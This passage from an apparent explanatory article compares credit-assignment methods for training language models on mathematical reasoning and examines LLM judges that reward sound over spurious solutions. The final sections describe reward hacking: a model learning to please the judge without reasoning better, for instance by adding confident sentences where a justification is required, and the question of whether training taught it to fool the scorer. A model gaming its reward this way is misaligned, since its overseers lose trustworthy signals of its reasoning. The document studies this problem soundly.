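| Rejected samples, from the first error on | −0.375 |

Liu and colleagues report that VPPO beat both ordinary RLVR and earlier methods based on step scores, whether the model had one attempt per problem or several. VPPO can also learn from a group of attempts with no right answers, where ordinary RLVR has no reward differences to learn from.

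But the first row of the table applies to every accepted sample, even one that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. VPPO doesn't check accepted samples for errors, so a flawed step that leads to the right answer receives the full +0.625. VPPO can discourage that step only through other samples in which it leads to a wrong answer. This works when the method usually fails, but it has almost no effect on a shortcut that usually succeeds. Running the error detector on accepted samples would fix this, but each false alarm would then penalize sound reasoning.

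### Credit for influential tokens

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, divide the credit within a sample according to how much each token influences the model's final answer. One version of their method changes tokens and measures the effect on the answer. Another uses less compute by estimating the effect from gradients. Both shift advantage from tokens with little influence to pivotal ones, while keeping the sample's total the same. Both clearly outperformed GRPO on mathematics problems.

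This directs credit away from text that doesn't affect the answer, much as the causal-importance rewards do. It doesn't identify spurious steps, because a spurious step can produce the answer. If a model writes "Bironas had a good day. 41 − 37 = 4", changing 37 to 36 changes the answer to 5, while deleting the first sentence doesn't change it. The method would move credit from the first sentence to the spurious equation, and so reinforce the equation more strongly than GRPO does.

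In a rejected sample, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the tokens that led to the wrong answer, which could well include the mistake. But whether the influential tokens are reinforced or penalized still depends on whether the final answer is correct. Influence shows which steps the model used, and checking whether those steps were valid requires a judge or another test.

### When the judge is wrong

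An imperfect judge can still change which path wins. On the rubric study's human-labelled solutions, Gemini accepted 83% of the sound ones and 3% of the spurious ones. Suppose a judge with these rates examines every accepted path on the field-goal question, and a path earns a reward of 1 only if it also passes the judge. The table shows how one expected-reward step of size 1 changes each path's logit.

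| Path | Answer check only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| z₁: 40 − 36 (sound) | +0.014 | +0.016 |
| z₂: 41 − 37 (spurious) | +0.14 | +0.001 |
| z₃: 10 − 6 (spurious) | +0.056 | +0.0004 |
| z₄: 40 − 37 (wrong) | −0.21 | −0.017 |

The sound path now gains on both spurious ones, although z₂ is still ten times as common. This depends heavily on the judge's error rate. If the judge accepted every sound path but also about 16% of the spurious ones, z₂'s logit would rise as fast as z₁'s, and with a more lenient judge it would rise faster. Also, only 2.5% of samples would earn the reward, compared with 30% under the answer check, so training would need many more samples or a better starting model.

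This calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge reliably accepts one kind of spurious solution, that kind gets the full reward every time, and training makes it more common. The average error rate measured before training therefore understates how often the judge will be wrong later. A model can learn to score higher with the judge without reasoning any better, for example by writing a confident sentence where the rubric requires a justification.

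In the rubric study, 17.6% of the solutions that the reward model gave a perfect 10 were spurious. It still detected spurious solutions much better than the two alternatives the researchers tried. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general model given a list of the failures and 0.38 for a model that scored individual steps. The reward model also stayed fixed while the model it was used to train changed, and the researchers warn that such a scorer may come to undervalue valid reasoning of a kind it hasn't seen.

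Gemini wrote the rubrics, provided the scores used to train the reward model and judged the final results, so a blind spot could affect all three stages. Among solutions that human labelers marked as spurious, Gemini wrongly accepted one of 153 from the rubric-trained model and eight of 152 from the other model, so rubric training doesn't seem to have taught the model to fool Gemini. But it was trained against the smaller reward model, and the human labels don't show how often it fooled that model.

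Judging also takes more compute than checking answers. An answer check compares two short strings, while the rubric reward needs a model to read each solution in full. With 200 training steps and batches of 512, a judge as large as the model being trained has to read at least 100,000 solutions. The judge also has to understand the problem. The researchers dropped every problem on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference, so the method is hardest to apply to problems that no available judge can solve.
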